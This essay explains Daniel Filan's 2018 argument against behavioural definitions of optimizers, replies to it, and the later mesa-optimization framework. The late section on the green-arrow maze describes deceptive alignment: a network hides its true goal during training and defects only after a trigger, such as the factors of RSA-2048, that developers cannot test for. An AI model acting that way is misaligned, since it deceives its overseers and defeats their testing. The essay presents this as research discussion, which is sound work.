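# Daniel Filan's "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers" and the problem of defining an optimizer

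## How optimization was defined before 2018

In computer science, optimization is the search for an outcome that scores well under an *objective function*, a fixed rule that gives each outcome a score, with higher scores being better. An optimization algorithm is a program that finds the best-scoring outcome or comes close to it. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from this textbook meaning. The word is harder to define when people apply it to things that nobody wrote as optimization programs, such as animals, evolution or trained neural networks. Some of these seem to be *optimizers*, systems that optimize for something, and others don't. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, there is still no accepted formal way to tell which are optimizers, though people tend to feel that they know one when they see it.

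In August 2018, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan published a short essay, "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers", which argued that a popular way of defining optimizers wrongly includes bottle caps and livers. The definitions he objected to date back to at least 2008. He wanted a better definition for a practical reason related to how engineers make AI systems.

### Optimizers that nobody meant to build

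Engineers make a modern AI system by training a neural network, which contains many adjustable numbers, rather than by writing rules by hand. They choose an objective function to score the network and then run *gradient descent*. The training program repeatedly computes which small change to each number would improve the score and makes those changes. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for acting well in some environment, and training produces a *controller*, a program that takes in observations and returns actions.

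Training is clearly optimization, because the objective function is written in the code. The controller is harder to classify. Gradient descent selected it because its actions earned high reward, and more than one kind of program can do that. It might be a large collection of heuristics, learned in training, that produce good actions without comparing alternatives. Or it might run a search, predicting where several actions would lead and choosing the best by some internal standard. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training could favor search because a model that must handle widely varied inputs may do better by planning an answer than by memorizing one for every situation.

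The internal standard may not match the training objective, because the two only have to agree on the training data. The same book compares this to an image classifier that learned to label white animals as dogs, a rule that happened to work on its training pictures. That classifier will make minor mistakes, such as labelling white cats as dogs. A controller with a similar flaw and the ability to plan would competently pursue the wrong goal, and developers who had seen only high reward would have had no warning.

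The worry is older than Filan's essay. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an encyclopedia-style article probably from 2016 according to the LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name, used human evolution as its example. Natural selection optimized DNA for copying itself and at some point produced brains, which pursue goals of their own. Those goals went along with reproduction for a long time, but no longer reliably did once brains began sharing ideas. The article suggested that AI developers could be safe if training pressure were knowably too weak to create something that pursued its own goals. According to the article, the pressure was too weak in all systems then existing, though not knowably so.

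That judgment is now out of date. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a controller that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The controller had no built-in planning procedure or explicit model of the puzzle, yet it behaved like a planner and played better with extra time to compute. Because complicated heuristics might have produced the same behavior, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activations whether the controller would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. The predicted pushes formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time,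 and the controller abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the controller's actions changed accordingly.

This supports half of the worry. A controller can learn to plan without anyone intending it to, but the plans here were for solving the puzzle, which it was trained to do.

The Sokoban work also illustrates a distinction that much of the later argument depends on. Under a *behavioural definition*, whether a system is an optimizer depends on what it does and the effects it has, while under a *mechanistic definition* it depends on the algorithm the system runs internally. Behavioural definitions apply to anything one can watch, including animals whose brains nobody can read. But running a controller is the risky part, so a developer would like to know beforehand whether it is an optimizer, and a mechanistic definition looks more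 promising for that. The best-known proposals before 2018 were behavioural.

### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, set out his measure of optimization power in two blog posts, *Optimization* (September 2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008). It measures how small a target a process hits. For example, almost none of the ways to arrange the roughly 10²⁹ atoms in a Toyota Corolla would give a working car, so whatever process produces cars is hitting a very small target.

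To calculate it, one needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is (for a finite list, counting will do). Take the outcome that actually happened and collect all the outcomes that rank at least as high. Divide the size of that set by the size of the whole space. The resulting fraction, *p*, is the probability that a random pick would have done at least as well, and

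optimization power = log₂(1/*p*) bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which a system reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so *p* = 2/8 = 1/4, and the system has exerted log₂ 4 = 2 bits of optimization. Reaching the best outcome would have taken 3 bits, and reaching the worst would have taken none, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each extra bit halves *p*, so 20 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in a million.

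The probability can also be defined without counting, since Yudkowsky also described the measure as how improbable the result would be without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accordingly uses a default distribution, or *baseline*, which is what one would expect if the system did nothing or took some default action. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The outcome and its rank are the same in both places, so the difference in bits comes entirely from the baseline. The commenter thought that finding the right baseline was more or less the entire problem.

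The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to fix this by including how much better each outcome is than the worst one, but found that adding a catastrophe with zero probability then changed the answer. The original measure leaves out how the system got its result. If one button brings about the best possible world and another delivers a taco, pressing the first counts for vastly more optimization power, even though both are equally easy to press.

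### When to call something an optimizer

A larger problem is that the calculation starts from a ranking of outcomes, and every outcome is at the top of some ranking. For example, 30 coin flips can produce about a billion different sequences. If a mind had wanted exactly the sequence that came up, it would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Nobody should conclude from this that such a mind existed, and Yudkowsky added two conditions to block the inference.

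One test for whether a system is an optimizer is whether stating what it wants, and how good it is at getting it, shortens the total message needed to describe what will happen. Suppose someone claims that a mind wanted a particular sequence of 30 coin flips. This fails the test, because specifying which of the roughly billion possible sequences the mind wanted takes 30 bits, the same number as listing the flips. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, passes. The short message "It is trying to win" lets an ordinary player predict that Deep Blue will win the game, even though the player could not predict its moves. A billiards table normally fails, because predicting where the balls will stop requires following every collision.

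This requirement is about predictions, and a large number of bits does not automatically satisfy it. Whether a result is evidence for an optimizer depends on how likely that result is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave an example. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024.

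Yudkowsky also required that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. His example was a coin that always lands heads. "The coin wants to land heads" is short and predicts every flip, so it would pass the message-length test. But "the coin always lands heads" predicts just as much without attributing a desire to the coin. In his view, describing a system by its goal is better when we can disturb the system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps and still predict that it will end up in a narrow range of outcomes.

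He called this an epistemic criterion, meaning that it depends more on what the observer knows and can work out than on the physics of the system. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as a machine without mentioning the human's goals, so by this criterion it would have no reason to call the human an optimizer, while the rest of us do have a reason to call the same human one. This is awkward for the developer in the earlier story, because someone who has a controller's code can in principle compute everything it will do, which makes them more like the powerful mind than like a chess player facing Deep Blue.

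Another commenter on the 2023 post found this hard to accept because it seems to imply that an optimization algorithm stops being one if you write it yourself and know where it will land. The reply was that knowing this only makes the result less surprising to you. Bits measure how much optimization is happening, and optimization itself should be defined another way, such as by a system's state moving up a ranking. I think most readers would agree that this saves the measure, but it gives up the two conditions as an account of what an optimizer is.

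### The intentional stance

Both conditions descend from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose term *intentional stance* Yudkowsky borrowed. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. If the clock has been filled with liquid helium, that assumption is no longer safe, and the prediction has to be made from the physical stance. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

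Dennett gave an example similar to the always-heads coin. He observed that the lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He ruled it out because we already knew the lectern would do nothing, so describing it as an agent adds no predictive power.

Dennett, though, was firmer than Yudkowsky about the powerful observer. He considered the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection about Martians who can predict every human movement from particle physics. They could foresee the exact finger motions of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But Dennett held that they would miss a real pattern if they did not also see that countless other motions would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well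 it works is an objective fact. So one can keep the predictive test without accepting that an optimizer stops being one when the observer is cleverer.

Three months before Filan's essay, Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) proposed a way to calculate which stance to take toward a system. They described a "device" directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimizes, then used Bayes' rule to compute, from a system's behavior alone, the probability that it is one or the other. They tried this out on objects moving around a toy grid. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether systems can be sorted this way even in principle, because a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

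### Oesterheld's formula

Caspar Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, reached a similar kind of definition starting from ethics. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy the preferences of everyone who has them. This is hard to apply to a purely physical world without knowing which lumps of matter have preferences and what they prefer. Oesterheld worked with simplified worlds made of cells that change state by a fixed rule. A "structure" is a pattern on a finite set of cells, and a utility function *u* assigns a score to each possible history of the world.

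His starting point was what one might do on meeting a very odd organism: put it in various environments and see what it increases. That is not enough by itself. Entropy goes up around almost everything, and nobody thinks that almost everything wants more entropy. To handle such cases he treated each utility function as a hypothesis about the structure and applied Bayes' theorem:

P(*u* | structure) = P(structure | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(structure)

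The left-hand side is how much *u* counts as the structure's goal. P(structure | *u*) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximize *u* would choose this structure, so it is higher for structures that serve *u* well. P(*u*) is the plausibility of the goal before looking at the structure. Oesterheld suggested making it lower for more complicated goals, which penalizes utility functions tailored to whatever the structure does. P(structure) is the sum of P(structure | *u*) × P(*u*) over all the candidate goals, and dividing by it makes the results sum to one.

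A toy case shows how this deals with entropy. Suppose there are four possible structures and two goals, equally likely beforehand. Only structure A serves the first goal, so an agent with that goal always picks A. All four serve the second goal equally well, so an agent with that goal picks A a quarter of the time. Then P(A) = ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 5/8, and if we find A, the probability of the first goal is ½ ÷ 5/8 = 4/5 and that of the second is 1/5. Finding a structure is weak evidence for a goal that any other structure would have served equally well. The other structures play the role of Yudkowsky's baseline here.

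Oesterheld's formula treats a structure as if someone had chosen it, though usually nobody did. He acknowledged that a purely physical world contains only the structure, and that its "true intentions" do not really exist. He therefore equated the claim that *u* is the structure's goal with the claim that maximizing *u* was the goal of an entity, possibly hypothetical, that chose the structure. By this definition, driving nails should score well as a hammer's own goal, because anyone who wanted nails driven would be quite likely to choose a hammer, even though it does nothing until somebody swings it. This may be tolerable in a theory of ethics, and Oesterheld expected meaningless structures to come out mostly indifferent between all outcomes, so that they would hardly affect the moral sum. But a developer inspecting a controller needs to know whether it pursues a goal or is merely what someone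 with that goal would have picked, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

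## Filan's 2018 argument: the bottle cap and the liver

Because the risk comes from running a controller, Filan wanted a definition that people could apply to an algorithm's source code. This rules out defining an optimizer as something we can't usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming it nearly maximizes some objective function. Under that definition, as under Yudkowsky's epistemic criterion, a system would stop counting as an optimizer when the developer checked its code.

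His example of an algorithm that we can recognize by reading it was gradient ascent, which is gradient descent used to raise a score instead of lowering it. He could tell that each iteration improves the objective a bit. Suppose the score is −(*x* − 3)², which is highest at *x* = 3, and a program starts at *x* = 0 and repeatedly adds a tenth of the slope to *x*. The slope is −2(*x* − 3), so each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. The distance shrinks from 3 to 2.4 to 1.92, and the score rises from −9 to −5.76 to about −3.69. We can tell from the update rule that this will continue, without running the program.

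A trained controller is much harder to read. Its code in the ordinary sense is a list of instructions for multiplying and adding, and nearly everything that distinguishes a planner from a set of heuristics is in the numbers that training produced. The kind of test Filan wanted would have to work on those numbers, and he did not have one. Most of the essay argues against a popular alternative.

Under that alternative, a system optimizes an objective function to the extent that the function reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or were doing some other random thing. Filan counted Yudkowsky's and Oesterheld's proposals as definitions of this type. Such a definition has the advantage of not depending on how clever the observer is, since a system makes the same difference whether or not anyone can predict it.

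### The bottle cap

Water is much more likely to stay in a bottle with its lid screwed on. If the lid were missing, loose, or had a hole in it, the water would probably get out eventually, by evaporating or because somebody knocked the bottle over. So by the definition above, the lid is optimizing for water staying in the bottle.

Suppose, for illustration, that an open bottle would have a 1/1,024 chance of still holding its water after a few months, and that the closed bottle does hold it. On Yudkowsky's measure, the lid has exerted log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimization power. A program that compared 1,024 equally likely options and picked the best one would get the same score, but the lid hasn't compared anything. In Filan's view, it is just a rigid object, designed by some optimizer that wanted the water to stay inside. He credited the example to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher,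 who came up with it in conversation.

Filan did not find the lid a very compelling counterexample, because Yudkowsky's full definition excludes it. Like the coin that always lands heads, the lid is better described without optimization, as "a rigid object of a certain shape". It is still a counterexample to using the comparison with a baseline alone, and to treating a large number of bits as proof of an optimizer.

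Filan was somewhat uncomfortable with this escape. Some systems fall short of the best result in ways that are complicated but easy to predict from their source code, and he thought these should surely still count as optimizers. For example, a chess program might search several moves ahead but have a bug that makes it treat its knights as worthless in every third game. Someone who assumed it was trying to win would predict those games badly, but could predict every move from the code. If having a better mechanical description disqualifies the bottle cap, it should disqualify this program too, even though the program really is searching for good moves.

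### The liver

The second example was Filan's own liver, which he chose because the same objection would not apply. The liver is a complex physical system, so nobody can dismiss it with a phrase like "rigid object". If it were absent or behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be far lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine the liver doing anything else that would make him much richer. It seems to follow that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

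Filan thought it was wrong to say that his liver maximizes his bank balance. He argued that it is more accurate to say that the liver detoxifies metabolites, synthesizes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion, even though this description is less precise. A commenter did not see why it was less precise. The question is fair, because without knowing a good deal of physiology, we can infer almost nothing about what a liver does from the claim that it maximizes his bank balance.

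The question also affects whether the liver is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's definition. Someone who knew only that the liver served Filan's bank balance would first have to work out that Filan needs to be alive to earn money. The goal of keeping him alive would give the same predictions with less reasoning, so a defender of Yudkowsky can reject the financial goal in favor of this shorter one. Oesterheld's formula would probably give a similar answer. An agent who wanted Filan rich would pick nearly the same liver as one who wanted him alive, so the liver is hardly evidence for one goal over the other, and the formula would rank whichever goal is simpler higher.

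Under both defenses, the liver still counts as an optimizer of survival, and Filan might not object to a claim of that kind, since he wrote that the liver "sort of optimises some aspects of my digestion". The bottle cap optimizes nothing, whereas the definition mainly goes wrong on the liver by attributing the wrong goal to it. For someone inspecting a controller, mistaking the goal could be as bad as mistaking a non-optimizer for an optimizer, since the worry was about a system that competently pursues something other than what its developers think.

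Filan gave two reasons why his liver increases his bank balance, neither of which requires the liver to be optimizing for money. First, evolution created the liver, and evolution was roughly an optimization process for agents that reproduce a lot, which has much to do with having money in the bank. Second, digestion is a necessary part of the larger process by which he earns a living.

### Replies to the essay

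One commenter pointed out that the bottle cap and the liver are both products of powerful optimizers, and proposed keeping the definition but changing what it defines. If an objective function reaches much higher values because a system exists, the system would count as *downstream from* an optimizer of that function, whether or not it is an optimizer itself.

Filan agreed that this was important but thought the new definition was still wrong. There would be no Holiday Inns without natural selection or the Earth's crust, so by this definition both are downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. His liver would likewise be downstream from an optimizer of his income. The commenter answered that the system must also be *causally* downstream from the optimizer, meaning that the optimizer helped cause it. That rules out the Earth's crust, which formed long before anyone wanted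 to build hotels. But to apply the condition, we already have to know which things are optimizers. It also doesn't help the developer much, because every trained controller is causally downstream from gradient descent, whether it plans or runs on heuristics.

Another suggestion, from a commenter, was to look at what comes between a system and its distant effects. The liver affects the bank account by affecting health, so it is better described as a health optimizer. But health itself results from more immediate effects, such as changes in the blood, and the commenter saw that if we always prefer the more immediate effect, we end up calling everything a maximizer of its own specific physical effects. To counter this, the commenter proposed a penalty for complicated descriptions.

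The size of that penalty might depend on who describes the system. For most people, a list of the liver's functions contains a lot of new information, so "health optimizer" is a good summary. A medical scientist would find the list nearly as simple as that summary and much more informative. A further reply tried to justify the choice of goal by compression: a model of the bank account compresses the brain's goal, but a model of health compresses the liver's goal better than the bank account does. Filan hoped that work on "natural subgoals" might lead to a more computational account of optimization, since a subgoal is a computational notion. These ideas don't help much with the lid, because it acts on the water directly and "keeps the water in" is about as simple as a goal can be.

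Another commenter proposed that an optimizer must have some awareness of a system's state, at least two options for affecting that system, and a connection from awareness to action that tends to increase an objective function. The lid fails because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver fails as an optimizer of bank balances because it senses blood, which is a very poor proxy for money. Bubbles in a liquid are a less clear case, which the commenter was happy to leave fuzzy. They move toward lower pressure, but they count as optimizers only if we say that they had the option of going elsewhere.

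This proposal classifies both of Filan's examples correctly by looking at how the system works, as he wanted. But it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of controller that the developer cares about. A robot whose only rule is to turn left whenever it sees a wall would pass, even though it never considers where turning left will lead, because it senses its surroundings, has more than one action available, and connects the two in a way that raises its reward.

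### The superintelligent bottle cap

In reply, one commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that was dedicated to staying on its bottle and had manufacturing arms to help. We could not expect to get it off, whereas an ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. The commenter suggested that the real difference is that a genuine optimizer succeeds in many more environments, including ones where somebody is working against it.

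This seems right about the two caps, but another reader asked how to count or weight environments. Boulders outperform individual humans at some tasks under a realistic distribution of circumstances, such as staying on the same hillside for a thousand years. The caps have the same problem. Suppose we try them in 100 situations, where the bottle falls over in 95 and a person unscrews the cap in 5. The ordinary cap succeeds 95 times and the superintelligent one 100 times, which doesn't look like a difference in kind. If a person unscrews the cap in 95 of the situations instead, the ordinary cap succeeds only 5 times. The size of the gap between the same two caps therefore depends on our list of situations, much as the number of bits depended on the choice of baseline.

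### Optimizers in the eye of the beholder

In the most sweeping reply, a commenter argued that optimizers exist only in the mind of a human who anthropomorphizes something. The commenter compared a bacterium, which moves up a sugar gradient, grows, divides and eventually dies, with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which move along a pressure gradient, grow, split, sometimes merge, and vanish at the surface. The two look very similar from outside, yet few people feel bad about turning off the stove. On this view, we don't treat bubbles as agents because we understand the physics and can make more whenever we like, and we might see a worm the same way if we understood it equally well.

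Filan replied with a counterexample, the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm, which is a standard method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. The program adds a bonus to each machine's average payoff so far, with larger bonuses for machines it has tried less often, and plays the machine with the highest total. Filan could completely understand a physical implementation and reproduce it at will, but it still seemed to him to be an optimization algorithm.

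The commenter was unsure whether the example applied, because it seemed to involve an agent who follows the algorithm. But Filan had specified something that implements the algorithm, which could be a machine. His example is good evidence that we can understand a system and still call it an optimizer. It can't show that the label corresponds to something in the machine, because it relies on how the machine seems to Filan, and the commenter had claimed that such impressions come from us.

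### A stronger player behind the chair

The baseline comparison falsely detects optimization in the lid and the liver. Filan's 2024 *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case where the comparison misses real optimization. The case is based on a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible.

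In Filan's version, he is playing Go fairly well, imagining what would happen after various moves and choosing the ones that make a win more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts playing really bad moves. Removing Filan or randomly rearranging his parts would therefore make his side more likely to win.

Suppose Filan wins 60% of such games and Shin would win 99% (both rates are invented). Filan's presence then lowers his side's chance of winning from 99% to 60% and raises its chance of losing from 1% to 40%. That makes a loss 40 times as likely, so the definition would count him as optimizing to lose. If Shin goes home, Filan thinks exactly as before, but removing him now means a forfeit, so his presence raises the chance of winning from 0% to 60%.

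Imagining both Filan and Shin gone might save the definition, but we would need a rule for which other parts of the world to remove along with the system, and it is hard to see what that rule would be without already knowing who is optimizing for what. Filan thought that some other definitions handle the case well, including Flint's, though perhaps only when the opponent is weaker.

Filan posted the case on *DanielFilan's Shortform Feed*, where Martín Soto questioned whether it succeeds. If Filan's goal were for his side to win, failing to let Shin play would be a shortcoming in his optimization. But he might still be optimizing very well for a different goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. Soto recognized that this reasoning could go too far, because we can describe anyone as optimizing really hard for exactly what they are doing. The natural remedy is to allow only simple goals,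 an approach Soto attributed to the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

Soto also saw a problem with that approach. Agents can be mistaken, and Filan doesn't know that Shin is there. In Soto's own example, Alice has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her exhaustive proof that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we judged her goal by the results, we would conclude that it is to destroy paintings.

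To avoid this, we have to ask what the button would do on average across the worlds Alice might be in, given her evidence. We could use the same starting probabilities for every agent, but then agents whose own probabilities differ would look silly to us. Or we could try to extract Alice's own probabilities, which means identifying the concepts she thinks in. Soto considered that the core problem. This is an odd conclusion for a defense of the behavioural approach, because finding out what Alice believes may well require looking inside her head, and Filan had argued since 2018 that a definition should involve a system's internal details.

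### Filan's review of the essay

Filan later reviewed his own essay for LessWrong's retrospective on its 2018 posts. He probably wrote the review in December 2019 or January 2020, since the deadline for reviews moved from December 31 to January 13, according to *The Review Phase*, a notice on the site. He still endorsed the essay and said it expressed a view that shaped his research, "that agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system."

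Filan saw the essay's main contribution as asking for a good definition of optimization that avoids the counterexamples and, ideally, lets people determine whether a controller is an optimizer without running it. As far as he knew, nobody had developed one. He did not think the essay had started a fruitful public conversation, and he wrote that any value it had lay in how it had changed other people's thinking about optimization.

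Another commenter was more positive and said that the bottle cap example had helped motivate the focus on internal workings in "Risks from Learned Optimization". That paper, published in 2019, gave its own mechanistic definition, but Filan evidently did not think it met his demand.

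## From 2019: defining an optimizer by its internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) called a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of candidates for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The candidates can be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. A planning program searches through plans, and gradient descent searches through settings of a network's weights, so both count.

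Suppose a maze has three routes to the exit, of 9, 12 and 15 steps. One program works out all three, scores each as minus its length, and takes the route with the highest score, −9. It meets the definition. Another program follows the same route from a stored list of turns. It doesn't meet the definition, because it doesn't generate or score any alternatives. An observer would see a difference between the programs only if something changed. For example, if a wall blocked the 9-step route, the first program could switch to the 12-step one, while the second would keep following its list and hit the wall.

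### Being optimized and optimizing

The paper's introduction uses the bottle cap as an example and cites Filan's essay. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who designed it by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues used "purpose" for what someone or something optimized a system to do, and "goal" for what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose, because training selects for something, but many have no goal. An image classifier's purpose, for example, is to label pictures with few errors, but it generally does no optimizing of its own.

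This is close to the idea of being "downstream from an optimizer" that a commenter had suggested to Filan. The paper applied it to training. The *base optimizer* is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the *base objective* is the standard it uses to select a network. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*. The prefix is meant as the opposite of "meta". The mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, not a small agent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to avoid the anthropomorphic connotations of the older term "optimization daemon".

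They also used the term *behavioural objective* for the objective that a system appears to pursue, judged from its behavior alone. More exactly, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning observes an agent's actions and infers which reward would explain them. A commenter objected that this definition was less precise than it sounded, because nobody had specified whether the perfect method should assume that the agent never makes mistakes, or how it should choose between rewards that explain the behavior equally well.

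The second gap affects the bottle cap. According to Hubinger and colleagues, even bricks and bottle caps arguably have a behavioural objective, but for a non-optimizer it might just be a function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. The cap is then perfect at behaving like a bottle cap, which is as uninformative as saying that the mind wanted exactly the 30 coin flips that came up. But "keep the water in" also fits most of what a cap does, and it is much more informative. The paper's reason for preferring the trivial objective is that the cap runs no search, so that objective can't be independent evidence that the cap isn't an optimizer.

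### How far the bottle cap supports the definition

The commenter who credited Filan's example with motivating the paper's framing saw it as a reason to care about an algorithm's internals and not just its behavior. The example doesn't quite show that, because it rules out only the comparison with a baseline. Yudkowsky's two conditions exclude the cap without anyone looking for an algorithm in it. Someone could also tell the superintelligent bottle cap from an ordinary one just by trying to unscrew both.

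Plants are more contested. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that most organisms, such as plants, aren't "trying" to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected. A commenter who favored Dennett's approach replied that a tree behaves as if it optimizes the sunlight reaching its leaves. Describing it this way helps us predict its behavior, whether the computation happened in the tree or in the evolution that produced it. The bottle cap example can't settle this disagreement, because knowing that a cap is meant to "keep the water in" helps us predict little that we couldn't predict from its shape.

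### The maze with the green arrow

In a February 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave a separate reason for looking inside a system. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. He wanted to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer, and he thought this was very hard to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. He didn't think behavioural definitions were necessarily wrong.

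Filan was surprised by this, since gradient descent mostly selects on behavior and people knew little about the internals of neural networks. Hubinger answered that a network that plans toward a goal and one that runs on heuristics can produce the same results throughout training and then act very differently in new situations.

In his example, developers train a network on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each, and reward it for reaching the end. They then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network may be unable to solve these, or it may competently navigate to either the end or the arrow. Both kinds of competent network would have earned the same reward in training, so the reward can't explain which one the developers got. Hubinger explained the outcome by the *inductive biases* of the training process, which are its tendencies to produce some kinds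 of program rather than others that perform equally well. One example is a bias toward simple programs. To work out which programs such a bias favors, we have to compare their simplicity, which depends on their internals.

This is a better argument for a mechanistic approach than the bottle cap, but it doesn't show that the mechanism to look for is search. The two competent networks differ in where they go, and either could be a planner or a set of heuristics. Developers could also learn a lot from behavior by moving the arrow before they rely on the network.

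Hubinger described a case where that kind of test would fail, which the 2019 paper calls *deceptive alignment*. A network has the goal of reaching arrows but realizes that training would change it if it went to them, so it heads for the end of each maze until it is confident that training is over. In an example he attributed to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the network waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published product of two very large primes. The network can easily check the factors, but the developers don't have the computing power to find them, so they can't put them in a test and could try any number of mazes without seeing anything wrong.

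### When training would favor search

Hubinger and colleagues had already considered which tasks would make training favor search. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess and Go have far more varied positions, and the best programs at the time played them using a hand-coded search guided by learned heuristics.

They explained the difference with a small model. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization in total, and the environment has *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has to divide its tuning among all *N*, whereas a search that the network runs itself can be devoted entirely to the situation at hand. If it costs training *f*(*x*) bits to build a search that contributes *x* bits, then each situation receives

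(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* bits,

and the model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this largest.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and a 20-bit search uses 300 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, tuned heuristics alone provide 1,000/10 = 100 bits for each kind, while the search option provides 700/10 + 20 = 90. With 100 kinds, heuristics alone provide 10 bits for each kind and the search option provides 7 + 20 = 27. The two options break even at 15 kinds of situation.

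Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that the situations have nothing in common. In chess, "don't leave your queen where a pawn can take it" is useful in many positions, so heuristics should do better than the formula suggests. They also expected a preference for short programs to favor search, since a procedure for solving any maze can be shorter than the list of turns for one long maze, and a preference for fast programs to favor heuristics.

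Even if search would perform best, gradient descent might not find it, because it works by small changes that mostly improve the score, and half of a search algorithm may be useless. The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that optimization algorithms that loop should generally be quite hard for gradient descent to discover. A commenter agreed that a network can't be much of an optimizer if information passes through it only once. But language models use their own output as their next input, and in long chains of thought they explicitly consider several courses of action. That seems a strong reply for language models, though their loop comes from how people run the network, so gradient descent did not have to discover it.

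### Filan's test cases

In the interview, Filan also asked whether he counted as a mesa-optimizer under the definition, given how much he does on autopilot, such as jumping at a loud noise or turning up for an interview because it is on his calendar. Hubinger answered that comparing all the options before every movement would take far too much computation, but that people still search some of the time and use search to revise the heuristics they follow the rest of the time. He counted humans as mesa-optimizers, though they would not be his first example.

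Filan then wondered whether deciding to play Go and afterwards planning his moves would make him a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because Filan would probably be using the same mental machinery for both. That would make Filan one optimizer that optimizes for different things at different times.

Hubinger's example of a system with a behavioural objective but probably no coherent mesa-objective was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The agents clearly behaved as if they were trying to win, but he guessed that they were mostly a loose collection of heuristics. Filan offered the thermostat as a simpler example. Hubinger called it an edge case because it is so simple that he wasn't sure it had even a behavioural objective, but he eventually accepted it as probably a good example.

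Filan's most revealing case was a maze program written by a very bad programmer. The variable "my_utility" holds a function that scores longer paths higher, and "my_maximizer" holds a procedure that minimizes whatever function it receives. Given routes of 9, 12 and 15 steps, the program picks the 9-step route. Hubinger said that its mesa-objective is the negative of the function called "my_utility", and that anyone whose tools showed the variable names but not the implementation could be badly misled. The example also complicates the requirement that a system explicitly represent its objective. The program explicitly contains a function for path length, but we can't tell whether it picks long or short paths until we know what the rest of the program does with that function.

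On AXRP, Filan asked whether an optimizer's objective is the function that the program uses or whatever the program in fact maximizes, since the optimizers he writes don't always find the true maximum. The same question applies to a chess program that sometimes treats its knights as worthless. Hubinger replied that the term "optimizer" applies only to models with a relatively coherent search process and objective. Many models have neither, and he accepted that some of these might be worth worrying about.

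### Objections to the search criterion

Several critics thought this definition was too narrow. A small network trained in a game with chests and keys learned to go to the nearest key. It did no explicit search, but in practice it was equivalent to a key maximizer. One critic therefore recommended studying "malign generalization", in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended objective doesn't, whether or not the system searches. The critic also doubted that humans meet the definition, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective function.

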